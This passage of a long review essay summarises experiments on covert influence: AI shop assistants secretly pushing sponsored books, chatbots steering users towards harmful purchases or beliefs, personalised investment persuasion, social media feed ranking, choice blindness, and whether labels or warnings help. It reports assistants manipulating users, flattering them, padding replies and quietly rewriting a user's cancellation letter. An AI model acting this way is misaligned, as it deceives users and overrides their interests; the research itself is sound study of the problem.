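A rough calculation suggests that the openly enthusiastic, persuasive assistant steered more people without their knowing it than the concealed one did, even though fewer people detected the concealed one. Compared with the 20% expected by chance, the persuasive assistant changed the choices of about 41 people in 100, and the concealed one about 21. If people who were steered reported bias as often as everyone else, the persuasive assistant steered about 32 in 100 without their reporting it, and the concealed one about 18. That assumption may be wrong, since people who noticed may have been harder to steer. But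 even if everyone who reported bias had also been steered, the persuasive assistant would have steered about 19 in 100 unnoticed, and the concealed one could have steered at most 21.

A company worried about complaints might still prefer to hide its aim. Users would be worst off if it could do so without softening the message, but these models did not achieve that.

### What the label changed

Sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 55.5% with the warning and labels, a difference that could be due to chance. Given the size of the groups, the true reduction could plausibly be anything from nothing to about 12 percentage points. The comparison is also slightly weaker than the others because the participants who saw labels took part in February 2026, while those who used the unlabelled persuasive assistant took part in January. Even with the labels, sponsored choices remained far above the 20%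 expected without promotion.

One reason may be that the label marked the promoted book but not the caveats about the other four, so a reader could know which book had a sponsor and still believe that the alternatives were dull. The assistant also argued just as hard for its books when they were labeled, and occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

The detection score of 35.1% is surprisingly low given that labels on the screen disclosed the promotion. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants saw the labels but did not connect them with the assistant's advice. The question may also have lowered the score. Someone who has read an open notice about promotion may not call it bias and so may answer no, and anyone who answered no scored zero, even if they could have named every sponsored book.

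### Keeping the book or taking a dollar

The researchers offered participants a dollar in place of the book they had chosen, to test whether they wanted it. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, depending on the version, and the differences were not significant. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, explained the purpose of the experiment, and let participants choose again.

The share of people who kept their book barely changed in the search version, but it fell by 3.2 points with the plain chat and by about 5 points in all three persuasive versions. Salvi and colleagues interpret the drop as reactance, but stress that most people who had kept their book still did. Both descriptions are fair. If 35% of people keep their book and that share then falls by 5 points, about one in seven of those who kept it has changed their mind.

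The drop was just as large among people who had seen labels throughout, so they evidently learned something from the full explanation that they had not learned from the labels. But the explanation also presented the experiment as a study of manipulation, which may have made a dollar seem like a way to express disapproval.

Salvi and colleagues conclude from the first choice that the assistant had created genuine conviction. The test is not very demanding. About two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book with an average price of $7.40, so most of them did not value their choice much in any version. The software had also picked the sponsored books at random, so they were as good as the others and a reader who took one lost little. In a real shop, the company that pays most for promotion may be selling something more expensive or less suitable, and customers might regret the purchase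 more.

### When the recommended option is harmful

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested advice that was harmful to the person receiving it. Their 233 participants considered imaginary purchases or emotional problems. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying an unneeded product or blaming oneself for a conflict. Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant and rated them again. The assistant was neutral, had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, or had that aim and a list of psychological tactics.

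In the emotional situations, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative assistant, compared with 12.8% with the neutral one. The gap was also large for purchases, at 61.4% versus 28.3% in the results section and 62.3% versus 35.8% in the abstract. The list of tactics did not detectably raise these rates, so a company would not need expertise in psychology to get a similar effect.

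The "neutral" assistant in this experiment tried to serve the user. It led people to switch to the best option in 31.7% of purchase decisions, compared with 5.3% for the manipulative assistant. Part of the gap between the groups therefore comes from good advice, so the comparison resembles the one between opposite steers in the experiment by Werner and colleagues. A group that reconsidered the situations without an assistant would show how much harm the manipulative advice did by itself.

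Most participants found even the manipulative assistants helpful, including 86.8% of those who used the simpler one for purchases. Only 13.2% of that group mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 28.9% of those whose assistant had the list of tactics. Sabour and colleagues did not ask about ulterior motives directly, so others may have had suspicions they didn't mention. Fewer than 10% of either group mentioned a motive when the advice was about a quarrel, perhaps because people are more alert when buying things, where they worry about being cheated by a salesman.

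### Choices that change while opinions of the assistant do not

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) tested whether users' ratings of an assistant would reveal its influence on them. Companies often collect such ratings and might expect people who feel manipulated to give low ones. In the study, 240 people with investing experience ranked three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, talked to an assistant built on GPT-5.4, and then ranked the companies again. The data came from real companies, and each had arguments for and against it, so any order was defensible.

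The researchers gave the assistant one of the six possible rankings to defend, regardless of the evidence or what the participant had chosen. They also varied two kinds of personalisation separately. In some conversations the assistant matched its style to the participant's personality, for example by using exclamation marks and emojis with extraverts. In some it tied its arguments to details such as the participant's age, income, job and values. Personalisation did not change the ranking it defended or the facts about the companies.

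Tying the arguments to people's lives raised the share of people who changed their ranking, from 35.0% to 59.2%, and moved rankings closer to the assistant's. Matching people's style had no statistically significant effect after correction for multiple tests. Neither kind of personalisation detectably changed how people rated the assistant's correctness, intelligence, likeability, trustworthiness or quality, or their willingness to use it again. The data make a moderate or large effect unlikely for most of these ratings, but likeability is less certain because personal arguments may have lowered it slightly.

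People who received personal arguments did rate the assistant's influence on them higher, at 5.20 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.46 for the others. They also recognised that it was using information about them, and the screen showed the assistant's ranking next to each participant's own, so the influence was not covert in the usual sense. But participants did not know that the researchers had assigned in advance the ranking, which the assistant presented as its own judgement.

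These participants noticed the influence and changed their rankings anyway, which is a problem for anyone who wants to protect people by making influence noticeable. But they may have had good reason to change. When several rankings are defensible, it is sensible to reconsider after someone points out that a volatile stock suits a person of thirty better than one about to retire. The personal arguments may have helped people apply facts they already had, as a good adviser would. But the assistant would have produced personal arguments for any of the six rankings.

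The personal arguments affected which company participants ranked first but made no detectable difference to their separate ratings of how likely they were to invest in each company.

In the flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues, personal references, if anything, weakened the assistant's influence. The results may differ because a person's income and age are relevant to how she should invest, while her hobbies have little to do with the budget of an invented city.

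### The same message without a speaker

Text assistants can steer people's choices, often without people reporting it. But the experiments were not designed to test whether the assistants' agent-like cues, or the lack of them, made any difference. In the book experiment, the persuasive chatbot spoke in the first person and took turns with the reader, unlike the search page. It also praised one book, criticized four others and used what the reader had told it. These differences in content could entirely explain why it was much more successful than the search page.

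The fairer comparison is between search and the plain chat, since both put sponsored books first and neither argued for them. If people were more guarded with a system that talks, fewer should have chosen a sponsored book in the chat than in search. Instead, slightly more did, and the detection scores were almost the same. This is only weak evidence against Crook, because placement barely influenced anyone in the search version, so there was almost nothing to resist. The chat also showed five books at a time instead of ten, which may have made the sponsored one more prominent.

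An assistant that uses emojis and exclamation marks seems more human than one that writes flat statements, so comparing the two styles provides another partial test. Participants in the stock experiment showed no sign of resisting the livelier assistant. They changed their rankings more often with it (53.3% against 40.8%), but this difference was not statistically significant after the correction. Like the flood-barrier experiment, this one had no version without a speaker.

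A researcher could separate the effect of the message from that of the speaker by showing people the persuasive assistant's descriptions with and without the chat. One group would chat with the assistant as before. The other would make similar requests on a search page and see the same books with the same praise and caveats, but without a greeting, a name or the word "I". If Crook is right, the search group should choose sponsored books more often and report bias less often. If the groups don't differ, the wording is enough to explain the steering. If the chat group chooses sponsored books more often, the speaker is making people easier to persuade, as the friendly robots seemed to.

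## Field experiments on social media feeds

Most laboratory experiments on rankings last a few minutes and involve choices that matter little to the participants. In field experiments, researchers change the feeds that people already use and ask about their opinions days or weeks later. The largest of these experiments measure political attitudes, which may be harder to influence because many people already have settled views.

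### Turning off the ranking on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US presidential election, academics and employees of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, tested the effect of removing algorithmic ranking from users' feeds. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, randomly assigned some consenting users to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, while the others kept the platform's ranked feed. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, covering both the vote and the dispute about its result.

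People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active there. On both platforms, they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in their positions on political issues, their political knowledge or their affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the other party and its supporters. In other experiments from the same collaboration, reducing reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources did not change attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*.

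This is good evidence that removing the ranking for three months has little effect on the attitudes of people who already use a ranked feed. It is weaker evidence that ranking has no influence, because a chronological feed also puts posts in an order, one that shows more from whoever posts most often. Switching feeds also changed several things at once, and their effects may have cancelled out. For example, less incivility might have made people warmer towards the other party, while more untrustworthy content might have made them colder.

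### The emergency measures after the vote

The ranked feed in this experiment also differed from Facebook's ordinary one. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 temporary changes to its ranking around the election, known as "break-glass" measures, and that Guess and colleagues had not reported them.

Meta has not published the full list of these measures. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes twelve of them from a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write. Some reduced a post's distribution in proportion to the likelihood, as estimated by software, that it was hate speech or incitement, so a post rated 70% likely lost 70% of its distribution. Another measure demoted posts with keywords about voter fraud, and others demoted publishers with low scores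 for news quality. Meta withdrew several of the measures in late November or December, before the experiment ended, and brought them back after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January.

The emergency measures matter most for the finding about untrustworthy content, whose share was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using a different dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. If 100 of every 10,000 posts in the chronological feed were untrustworthy, the ranked feed would have about 59 per 10,000. If the measures had cut the ranked feed's number by 24%, it would have been about 78 without them, so they would explain nearly half of the gap between the two feeds.

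That calculation is rough because Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets, while Guess and colleagues classified content by whether the user who posted it had repeatedly broken the platform's rules on false information. A comparison over time also cannot separate the effect of the measures from that of other changes in the news, such as a surge of false claims about the election, which may have hidden part of the drop.

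With Facebook's ordinary ranking, the two groups would probably have seen more similar amounts of untrustworthy content, which gives no reason to expect a larger difference in their attitudes. But the ordinary ranking may have differed in other ways too, so the experiment can't show how it would have affected their attitudes.

Thorp and Vinson (2024) drew attention to the problem the same month in *Context matters in social media*, an editorial in Science, which had published the study. The researchers who ran the study stand by their results, according to Jackson. University College Dublin, where one of the critics works, reports that Meta funded the study and supplied 12 of its co-authors, though Meta says it had no right to approve the article before publication. Bagchi and colleagues do not accuse Meta of changing the feed to influence the study, but they warn that a platform could do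 so because it does not have to announce ranking changes in advance.

### Switching the ranking on at X

Guess and colleagues tested only the effect of turning the ranking off. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of turning it on and of turning it off, without the platform's cooperation. In 2023, X users could choose between a ranked feed called "For you" and a chronological one called "Following". The ranked feed reordered posts and added some from accounts the user didn't follow.

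The researchers recruited American users who were active on X at least several times a month. In July 2023 they surveyed these users, randomly assigned each to the ranked or chronological feed, and offered to pay them for keeping to it until a second survey about seven weeks later. Both surveys were completed by 4,965 people. Before the experiment, 76% of them had used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one. The assignment therefore turned the ranking on for some participants, turned it off for others, and left the rest with the feed they already used.

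The table shows each group's results in per cent. The row on policy priorities gives an average score, and the other rows give shares of people.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Ranking switched on | Stayed ranked | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X no less than before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Finds the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
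| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Switching the ranking on raised the priority people gave to issues Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points. It also raised the share who found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable by 5.5 points, and made people less likely to view Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, favourably. Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect. Neither change significantly affected which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other party.

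These comparisons group everyone by the feed they were assigned, whether or not they kept to it. About 85% said they had kept to it always or most of the time, and estimates for those people alone were very similar.

The sizes of the effects are uncertain because only 1,206 participants had started with the chronological feed. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 8.7 points on policy priorities, and from 0.8 to 10.2 points on views of the Trump investigations. The evidence is stronger when Gauthier and colleagues combine all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the ranking on moved this index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction. If opinions follow a bell curve, the average person who switched was then more conservative than about 55% of those who kept the chronological feed.

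Switching off the ranked feed moved the index by only 0.02 standard deviations among the 3,759 people who started with it. A shortage of data does not explain the lack of effect, because this group was the larger sample.

### Why switching off may come too late

X's ranked feeds contained somewhat more conservative content than its chronological feeds. The researchers recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for participants who installed a browser extension. Posts that a language model classified as conservative made up 17.1% of the ranked feeds and 14.6% of the chronological ones, while the share of liberal posts was only one percentage point higher in the ranked feeds. The difference in sources was larger. News organisations supplied 11.3% of the posts in ranked feeds, compared with 26.7% in chronological ones. Political activists supplied 27.3% of the posts in ranked feeds and 21.5%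 in chronological ones.

Gauthier and colleagues think the ranking had a lasting effect because it changed whom people followed. For example, a user might see a post by a conservative activist in the ranked feed, like it and follow the account. If she later switches to the chronological feed, the activist's posts still appear there. Participants who had the ranking switched on became more likely to follow conservative activists, but not liberal accounts. For the small group who installed the extension, the researchers also compared what people's chronological feeds contained, or would have contained, at the end of the experiment. Posts by conservative accounts were 9 percentage points more common in the feeds of people who had spent seven weeks with the ranking than in the feeds of those who hadn't.

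A few new accounts can change a chronological feed considerably, because it shows everything they post. If someone follows 100 accounts that each post once a day, and then adds five activists who each post ten times a day, the activists supply a third of her feed. In the formal models of preference shift, the feed changes a user's tastes. Here it may also change which accounts she follows, and that list stays the same until she edits it.

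This could explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect on attitudes. Their participants had used ranked feeds before the experiment and may have kept the opinions they formed and the accounts they started following because of those feeds. On X, participants who had just switched the ranking on ended up with roughly the same views as those who had used it all along, as the table shows. This would be expected if long-term users had already changed in the same way.

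Experiments in which people leave a platform also fit, because leaving removes both the accounts and the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018, in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. Another, from 2020, suggested that deactivation reduced votes for Trump, but the effect did not meet the significance threshold that the researchers had set in advance.

However, the people who had the ranking switched on had previously chosen the chronological feed over the default, and they were older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. The asymmetry remained after the researchers reweighted these users' answers so that the two groups matched on such characteristics. But the researchers did not measure, for instance, users' wish for control over their feeds, which could lead someone both to choose the chronological feed and to react differently to the ranked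 one.

The evidence that followed accounts sustain the effect is also correlational. Gauthier and colleagues did not assign people to follow anyone, so people may have followed activists partly because their views had become more conservative. A researcher could test this by switching the ranking on for everyone, switching it off after seven weeks, and restoring the original list of followed accounts for a random half. If the accounts sustain the effect, opinions should drift back further in that half.

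The direction of the effect may be specific to X in the summer of 2023. The effect seemed to come mostly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. A platform with a different owner or different users might move opinions to the left or not at all. X has since changed how it ranks posts, including with new weights that it published in August 2026.

### Re-ranking hostile posts

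Switching between two feeds changes so much that it is hard to tell which content matters. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one kind of content. *Science* published their experiment in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

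They recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024 and whose feeds contained at least 5% political posts. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the ranked feed before it appeared on the screen and worked as follows:

1. The extension sent each batch of about 35 posts to the researchers' server.
2. A classifier picked out the political posts.
3. A language model, GPT-3.5, checked each of these for eight attitudes, such as dislike of the other party's supporters, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile.
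4. The server changed the order and returned the feed, which took about three seconds when someone first opened X.

In one experiment, with 727 people, the server pushed hostile posts far down the feed for half of the participants. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted hostile posts from people on the participant's own side. Both experiments had a control group with an unchanged feed. The treatment lasted seven days, after three days without changes.

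The researchers then asked participants how warmly they felt towards supporters of the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. People who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Either effect could plausibly be as small as about 0.2 degrees or as large as 4 or 5. Short surveys inside the feed gave similar results and showed changes of about 5 points in anger and 4 in sadness. The researchers no longer detected the changes in emotion after the experiment.

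Piccardi and colleagues compare the two-degree effects on warmth to three years or more of rising hostility between American parties. The comparison makes the effects sound large because feelings have cooled slowly, by only about 0.7 degrees a year on these figures. The final measurement came the day after the treatment ended, so the effects may have faded quickly.

The effects do not seem to scale simply with the number of hostile posts. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, of which about 17 would normally have been hostile. Demoting hostile posts cut that number by 91%, or roughly 15 a day, and inserting them raised it by 23%, or roughly 4 a day, but the two effects were about the same size. Perhaps each inserted post had more influence because the server chose from the most hostile ones available. The estimates are also imprecise enough that one effect could actually be several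 times larger than the other.

One week of re-ranking changed affective polarisation in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, but seven weeks of X's own ranking did not in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment. This may be because demotion removed nearly all the hostile posts, whereas switching to a chronological feed replaces some posts with others, many of which may be just as hostile.

### What participants knew, and what the platforms intended

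All these experiments randomly assigned changes to people's feeds, so the differences in attitudes are good evidence that ranking influences users. It is less clear how much of this influence users noticed. In *Does X’s Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, a summary for Bocconi University, Costa writes that users changed their views "without necessarily realizing why". This is plausible, but the main results don't measure whether users realized why. Participants did know which feed they were using, because the researchers had told them to use it.

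When Piccardi and colleagues asked participants after the experiment, 74.2% said they had noticed no impact from the extension on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes that the researchers had not made. However, the 74.2% includes the control groups, whose feeds had kept their original order, so "no impact" was nearly the right answer for them. Comparing the treated participants with their control group would better show whether people noticed the changes. The inserted posts also resembled what X might have shown anyway, so users would have had little to notice unless they could see the original feed.

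It is also unclear whether anyone intended the shift to the right on X. Elon Musk owned the platform at the time, but did not endorse Trump until a year later. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content after its introduction in 2016, under different owners. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that the change in attitudes may be a by-product of ranking for engagement when the most engaging political posts happened to be conservative. Intent is clearer for the emergency measures on Facebook, which Meta made specifically to limit certain kinds of political content.

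None of the experiments varied agent-like cues in the feed itself. The ranked, chronological and re-ranked feeds all looked like a list of posts. The posts, though, came from people and organisations, often with a name and a photograph. A reader can see that an activist is trying to persuade her, and may be on her guard against him, without considering why the feed showed her his post. If Crook is right, she is likely to discount the activist's arguments but not to allow for how the feed selected the posts.

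### Engagement and what users want

A feed can also show someone things she would rather not see without changing her political opinions. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological order and asked users about the posts. The ranking amplified emotional posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts the ranking selected, which is evidence against the assumption that people want whatever they respond to.

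Milli and colleagues also explored ranking posts by users' stated preferences. The resulting feed contained less anger and hostility, but it may have contained more posts that agreed with users' existing views.

Piccardi and colleagues found that changing how many hostile posts people saw had no significant effect on how often they visited X, how long they stayed or how often they liked and reshared posts. Platforms might fear that less hostility would mean less use, and the experiment could have missed effects that a company would care about. People shown more hostile posts reshared 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in the control group, and even this difference was not statistically significant.

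Asking people to rate posts would not reveal overuse, because a viewer at ten at night may prefer the next cooking video to every other clip and still wish she had gone to bed.

The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied overuse of social media in *Digital Addiction* (2022). They paid some people to use social media less for a limited time and let some set limits on their own future screen time. People continued to use social media less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly a habit. Those who could set limits substantially reduced their use, though someone with perfect self-control would not need such limits. Using a model fitted to these results, the economists estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

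This is better evidence of overuse than surveys in which people say they spend too much time online, because participants acted on their wish to use the apps less. But the 31% depends on the model, and it covers everything that draws people to these apps, including messages from friends and notifications, so it does not show how much of the overuse is due to ranking. The feed experiments show that ranking increases use. People spent less time on Facebook and Instagram when their feeds were chronological, and people on X became more engaged when ranking was turned on. But Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being in either direction.

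## What users notice, and whether warnings and labels protect them

Field experiments show that a feed can change its users' opinions, but few establish what those users knew about it. A user may fail to notice four things, and researchers have to check each in a different way.

| What the user may not notice | How a researcher could check |
|---|---|
| The system selects what she sees | Ask whether the feed shows everything that her friends post |
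| It favours something | Show her several lists and ask which of them favours a particular brand |
| How it does so | Ask what moves a clip up the list, and compare her answer with the actual ranking |
| Her own choice moved | Compare what people report with the difference between randomly assigned groups |

A single question, such as "Did the feed influence you?", does not distinguish between these. A viewer may answer no because she thinks the feed shows everything, or because she knows it favours clips that hold her attention but believes she would have stayed up anyway. A yes may simply express a general distrust of technology companies.

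Nobody can directly observe whether steering changed a particular person's choice. Suppose that 30 of 100 people choose a book without promotion and 50 of 100 choose it with promotion. If all 50 say they would have chosen it anyway, about 30 are right and about 20 are wrong, assuming the promotion put nobody off, but a researcher can't tell which ones are wrong.

### Why people's own accounts are weak evidence

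The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often explain their behaviour with plausible theories rather than by observing what caused it. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all said no when the researchers asked whether it could have mattered. People may therefore also leave out the order of a list when they explain what they chose from it.

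In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In some rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in about 13% of these rounds, and in no more than 26% even counting those who claimed afterwards to have noticed. Many of the others explained a choice they had not made, and some praised features, such as earrings, that appeared only in the photograph they had rejected. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

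The faces belonged to strangers and the choice had no consequences, so people may notice a swap more easily when they care about the result. The swap also came after the choice, whereas a ranking influences people before they choose. Still, the experiment shows that a fluent, sincere explanation is poor evidence that someone knows why she chose as she did.

Something similar can happen with a text assistant. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, had 360 people manage an imaginary $10,000 investment in a start-up. Each used a scripted assistant to write a letter supporting the company. Later in the story, another investor pulled out, and every participant decided to withdraw and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the change, and 45 sent it. As a group, the 60 rated the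 assistant's efforts to change their minds at 2.37 on a seven-point scale, about the same as the 2.57 from people whose assistant wrote what they asked for.

Choice blindness may explain only part of this result. After sending the letter, 34 of the 45 said they now intended to suspend the investment. Yang asked about intentions only after people had sent the letter, so these 34 may have read the change and agreed with it. Many participants were wavering anyway, since 43% of those who got the right letter also ended up preferring suspension. The other 11 still wanted to cancel, so they are more likely to have overlooked what their letter said.

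### Telling suspicion from perception

Even a specific question about bias can mislead if everyone who answers it has seen a biased list. Suppose two groups of users each judge 100 lists that a company has arranged to favour its own products and 100 neutral ones.

| Users | Steered lists they call biased | Neutral lists they call biased |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 60 | 55 |
| Perceptive | 45 | 10 |

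Calling a steered list biased is a hit, and calling a neutral list biased is a false alarm. A researcher who used only steered lists would conclude that the suspicious users were more aware, at 60% against 45%. In fact they can barely tell the lists apart. Psychologists often combine the two rates into one measure of sensitivity,

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. Someone who guesses scores 0. Here the suspicious users score 0.13 and the perceptive ones 1.16.

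How often users' objections are right also depends on how common steering is. If companies steer 100 of every 1,000 lists, even the perceptive users would correctly object to 45 of them and wrongly object to 90 neutral ones, so two-thirds of their objections would be mistaken.

### What people know about feeds and manipulative designs

In the best-known study of whether people realise that their feeds are filtered, *"I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]"* (2015), Eslami, Rickman and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users and found that 62.5% did not know that an algorithm chose which of their friends' posts appeared. The researchers then showed participants the posts that the feed had left out. Some participants had assumed that friends whose posts they never saw were avoiding them or had lost interest. They had mistaken the software's filtering for their friends' behaviour,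 which fits Crook's idea that people look for agents in familiar places and miss unfamiliar ones.

Later surveys are larger but rely on people's ratings of their own knowledge. Gran, Booth and Bucher (2021) reported in *To Be or Not to Be Algorithm Aware* that 61% of Norwegians said they had no or low awareness of algorithms. Awareness may have changed even though this figure is similar to the earlier one. Someone who knows that TikTok picks her videos may still say she knows little about algorithms, because the word suggests mathematics.

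People are more likely to know that a feed is personalised than to spot a particular trick. "Dark patterns" are interface designs that mislead or pressure users, such as a prominent "accept" button beside a barely visible "decline". In *UI Dark Patterns and Where to Find Them* (2020), Di Geronimo, Braz and colleagues found such patterns in 95% of 240 popular apps, then asked 589 people to watch apps in use and look for malicious design. Of those who watched an app that contained dark patterns, 55% found no malicious design, 20% were unsure and 25% found some. People did better once they knew what dark patterns were.

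Patterns that people overlook can still influence their choices. Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested mild and aggressive designs for selling a dubious subscription. The mild designs more than doubled sign-ups and often went unnoticed, while the aggressive ones provoked a backlash, according to *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025).

People also misjudge how much a biased system has affected them. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot tested this in *How Human–AI Feedback Loops Alter Human Perceptual, Emotional and Social Judgements* (2024). In one experiment, participants judged how many dots in a moving cloud were going in a given direction, and saw answers from an accurate algorithm, a consistently biased one and a noisy one. Participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them most, and rated the biased one's influence about as low as the noisy one's. But the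 biased algorithm made them more biased by about as much as the accurate one made them more accurate. Perhaps people only count an algorithm as influencing them when they think they have learned something from it.

### Manipulation that passes for help

With chatbots, a trick is harder to distinguish from good manners. Shi and colleagues interviewed 34 regular users of language models, all under 30, about eleven short conversations. For each conversation, participants read a manipulative reply and a neutral reply to the same request, in random order, and said whether either felt manipulative or deceptive.

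Of the 34 participants, 31 objected when an assistant answered a question about bedroom lighting with links to products. Only 17 recognised excessive flattery, and 19 recognised padding, meaning a needlessly long reply that prolongs the conversation. Participants often took flattery for politeness and padding for thoroughness. In one conversation, a user had stopped taking medication, and the assistant congratulated her on her courage. One participant called this reply "heart-warming", then felt deceived after reading a neutral reply that suggested seeing a doctor.

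These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because participants saw a neutral reply beside the manipulative one and an interviewer asked them about deception. The totals also conflict, since Shi and colleagues report that participants recognised the manipulative reply in 82.9% of cases but also an average of about 7.5 recognised out of the 11, or 68%. The higher figure may include people who agreed only after the interviewer had explained the pattern.

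Participants still preferred the manipulative reply in 57 of the 310 cases where they were counted as having recognised the pattern. One knew that an assistant's estimate of her IQ was inflated but liked having a number anyway. That is not obviously a failure, since people also enjoy compliments from friends without quite believing them.

### Alerts, disclosed defaults and AI labels

In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2017), Epstein, Robertson and colleagues tested whether warnings would weaken the effect of biased search results on undecided voters, in experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries. Without a warning, biased rankings raised support for the favoured candidate by 39.0%, on the same measure as in the San Diego experiments. An alert about the bias reduced this to 22.1%, and a more detailed alert reduced it to 13.8%. People who saw alerts clicked on more of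 the lower-ranked results and spent more time on them, which may be why the alerts helped. But even the detailed alert left about a third of the effect, and only alternating the two candidates' results eliminated it.

Disclosing a default seems to do much less. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, asked 758 people to fill in an imaginary advance directive, a document that states what medical care someone wants if she becomes too ill to decide. The form had a preselected preference, either for prolonging life or for comfort. The researchers told some people about the default beforehand and others afterwards, and then let them revise their choices. The default still influenced choices in both groups.

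Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018) found the same with real money in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*. They gave 480 people €10 each and invited them to contribute to climate protection. A default contribution of €8 raised the amounts people gave. Telling people that the default might influence them, what its purpose was, or both did not significantly reduce its effect. Some people may have read the notice and decided that €8 was a good idea, in which case the disclosure worked as it should without changing what they gave.

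*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an AI had written the message, some that a human expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it, but neither label significantly changed how far people's views moved.

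Participants in this experiment knew that they were reading an argument, whoever had written it. The label didn't show that the argument was one-sided or what it left out. A search alert is more useful because it identifies the problem and appears on the same page as the remedy. This may be why the alerts worked better, but that is only a guess because the studies differ in many other ways. Labelling individual items doesn't guarantee detection either. When Salvi and colleagues labelled the sponsored books in their shop, the detection score was still only 35.1%.

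Disclosure can also backfire. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people gave biased advice too much weight after a disclosure, or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

### Warnings during a conversation

Smith and colleagues built an interface that labels a chatbot's manipulative replies as they arrive. It highlights the wording, names the tactic and explains the hidden aim it may serve. One participant in an early interview had felt pushed by the chatbot without knowing how, and the labels gave them a name for the feeling. People saw little reason to read the explanations when the manipulation was obvious, so the researchers made it subtler for the main experiment.

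In that experiment, 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on one of eight topics, and the chatbot secretly pushed all of them towards a harmful belief. Agreement with that belief rose by 15.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100 without the warnings and by 3.3 points with them, a difference of about 12 points (plausible range 8 to 16). Participants with warnings also trusted the chatbot's intentions less, at 3.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.02. About 40% of their messages still showed no resistance.

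This effect is much larger than any general label has produced. Some of it may come from participants giving the answer that the repeated warnings of manipulation implied was right. The experiment also had no honest chatbot, so it cannot show whether the warnings improved people's judgement or made them more distrustful in general. People might have rejected good advice too if it had appeared with the same warnings.

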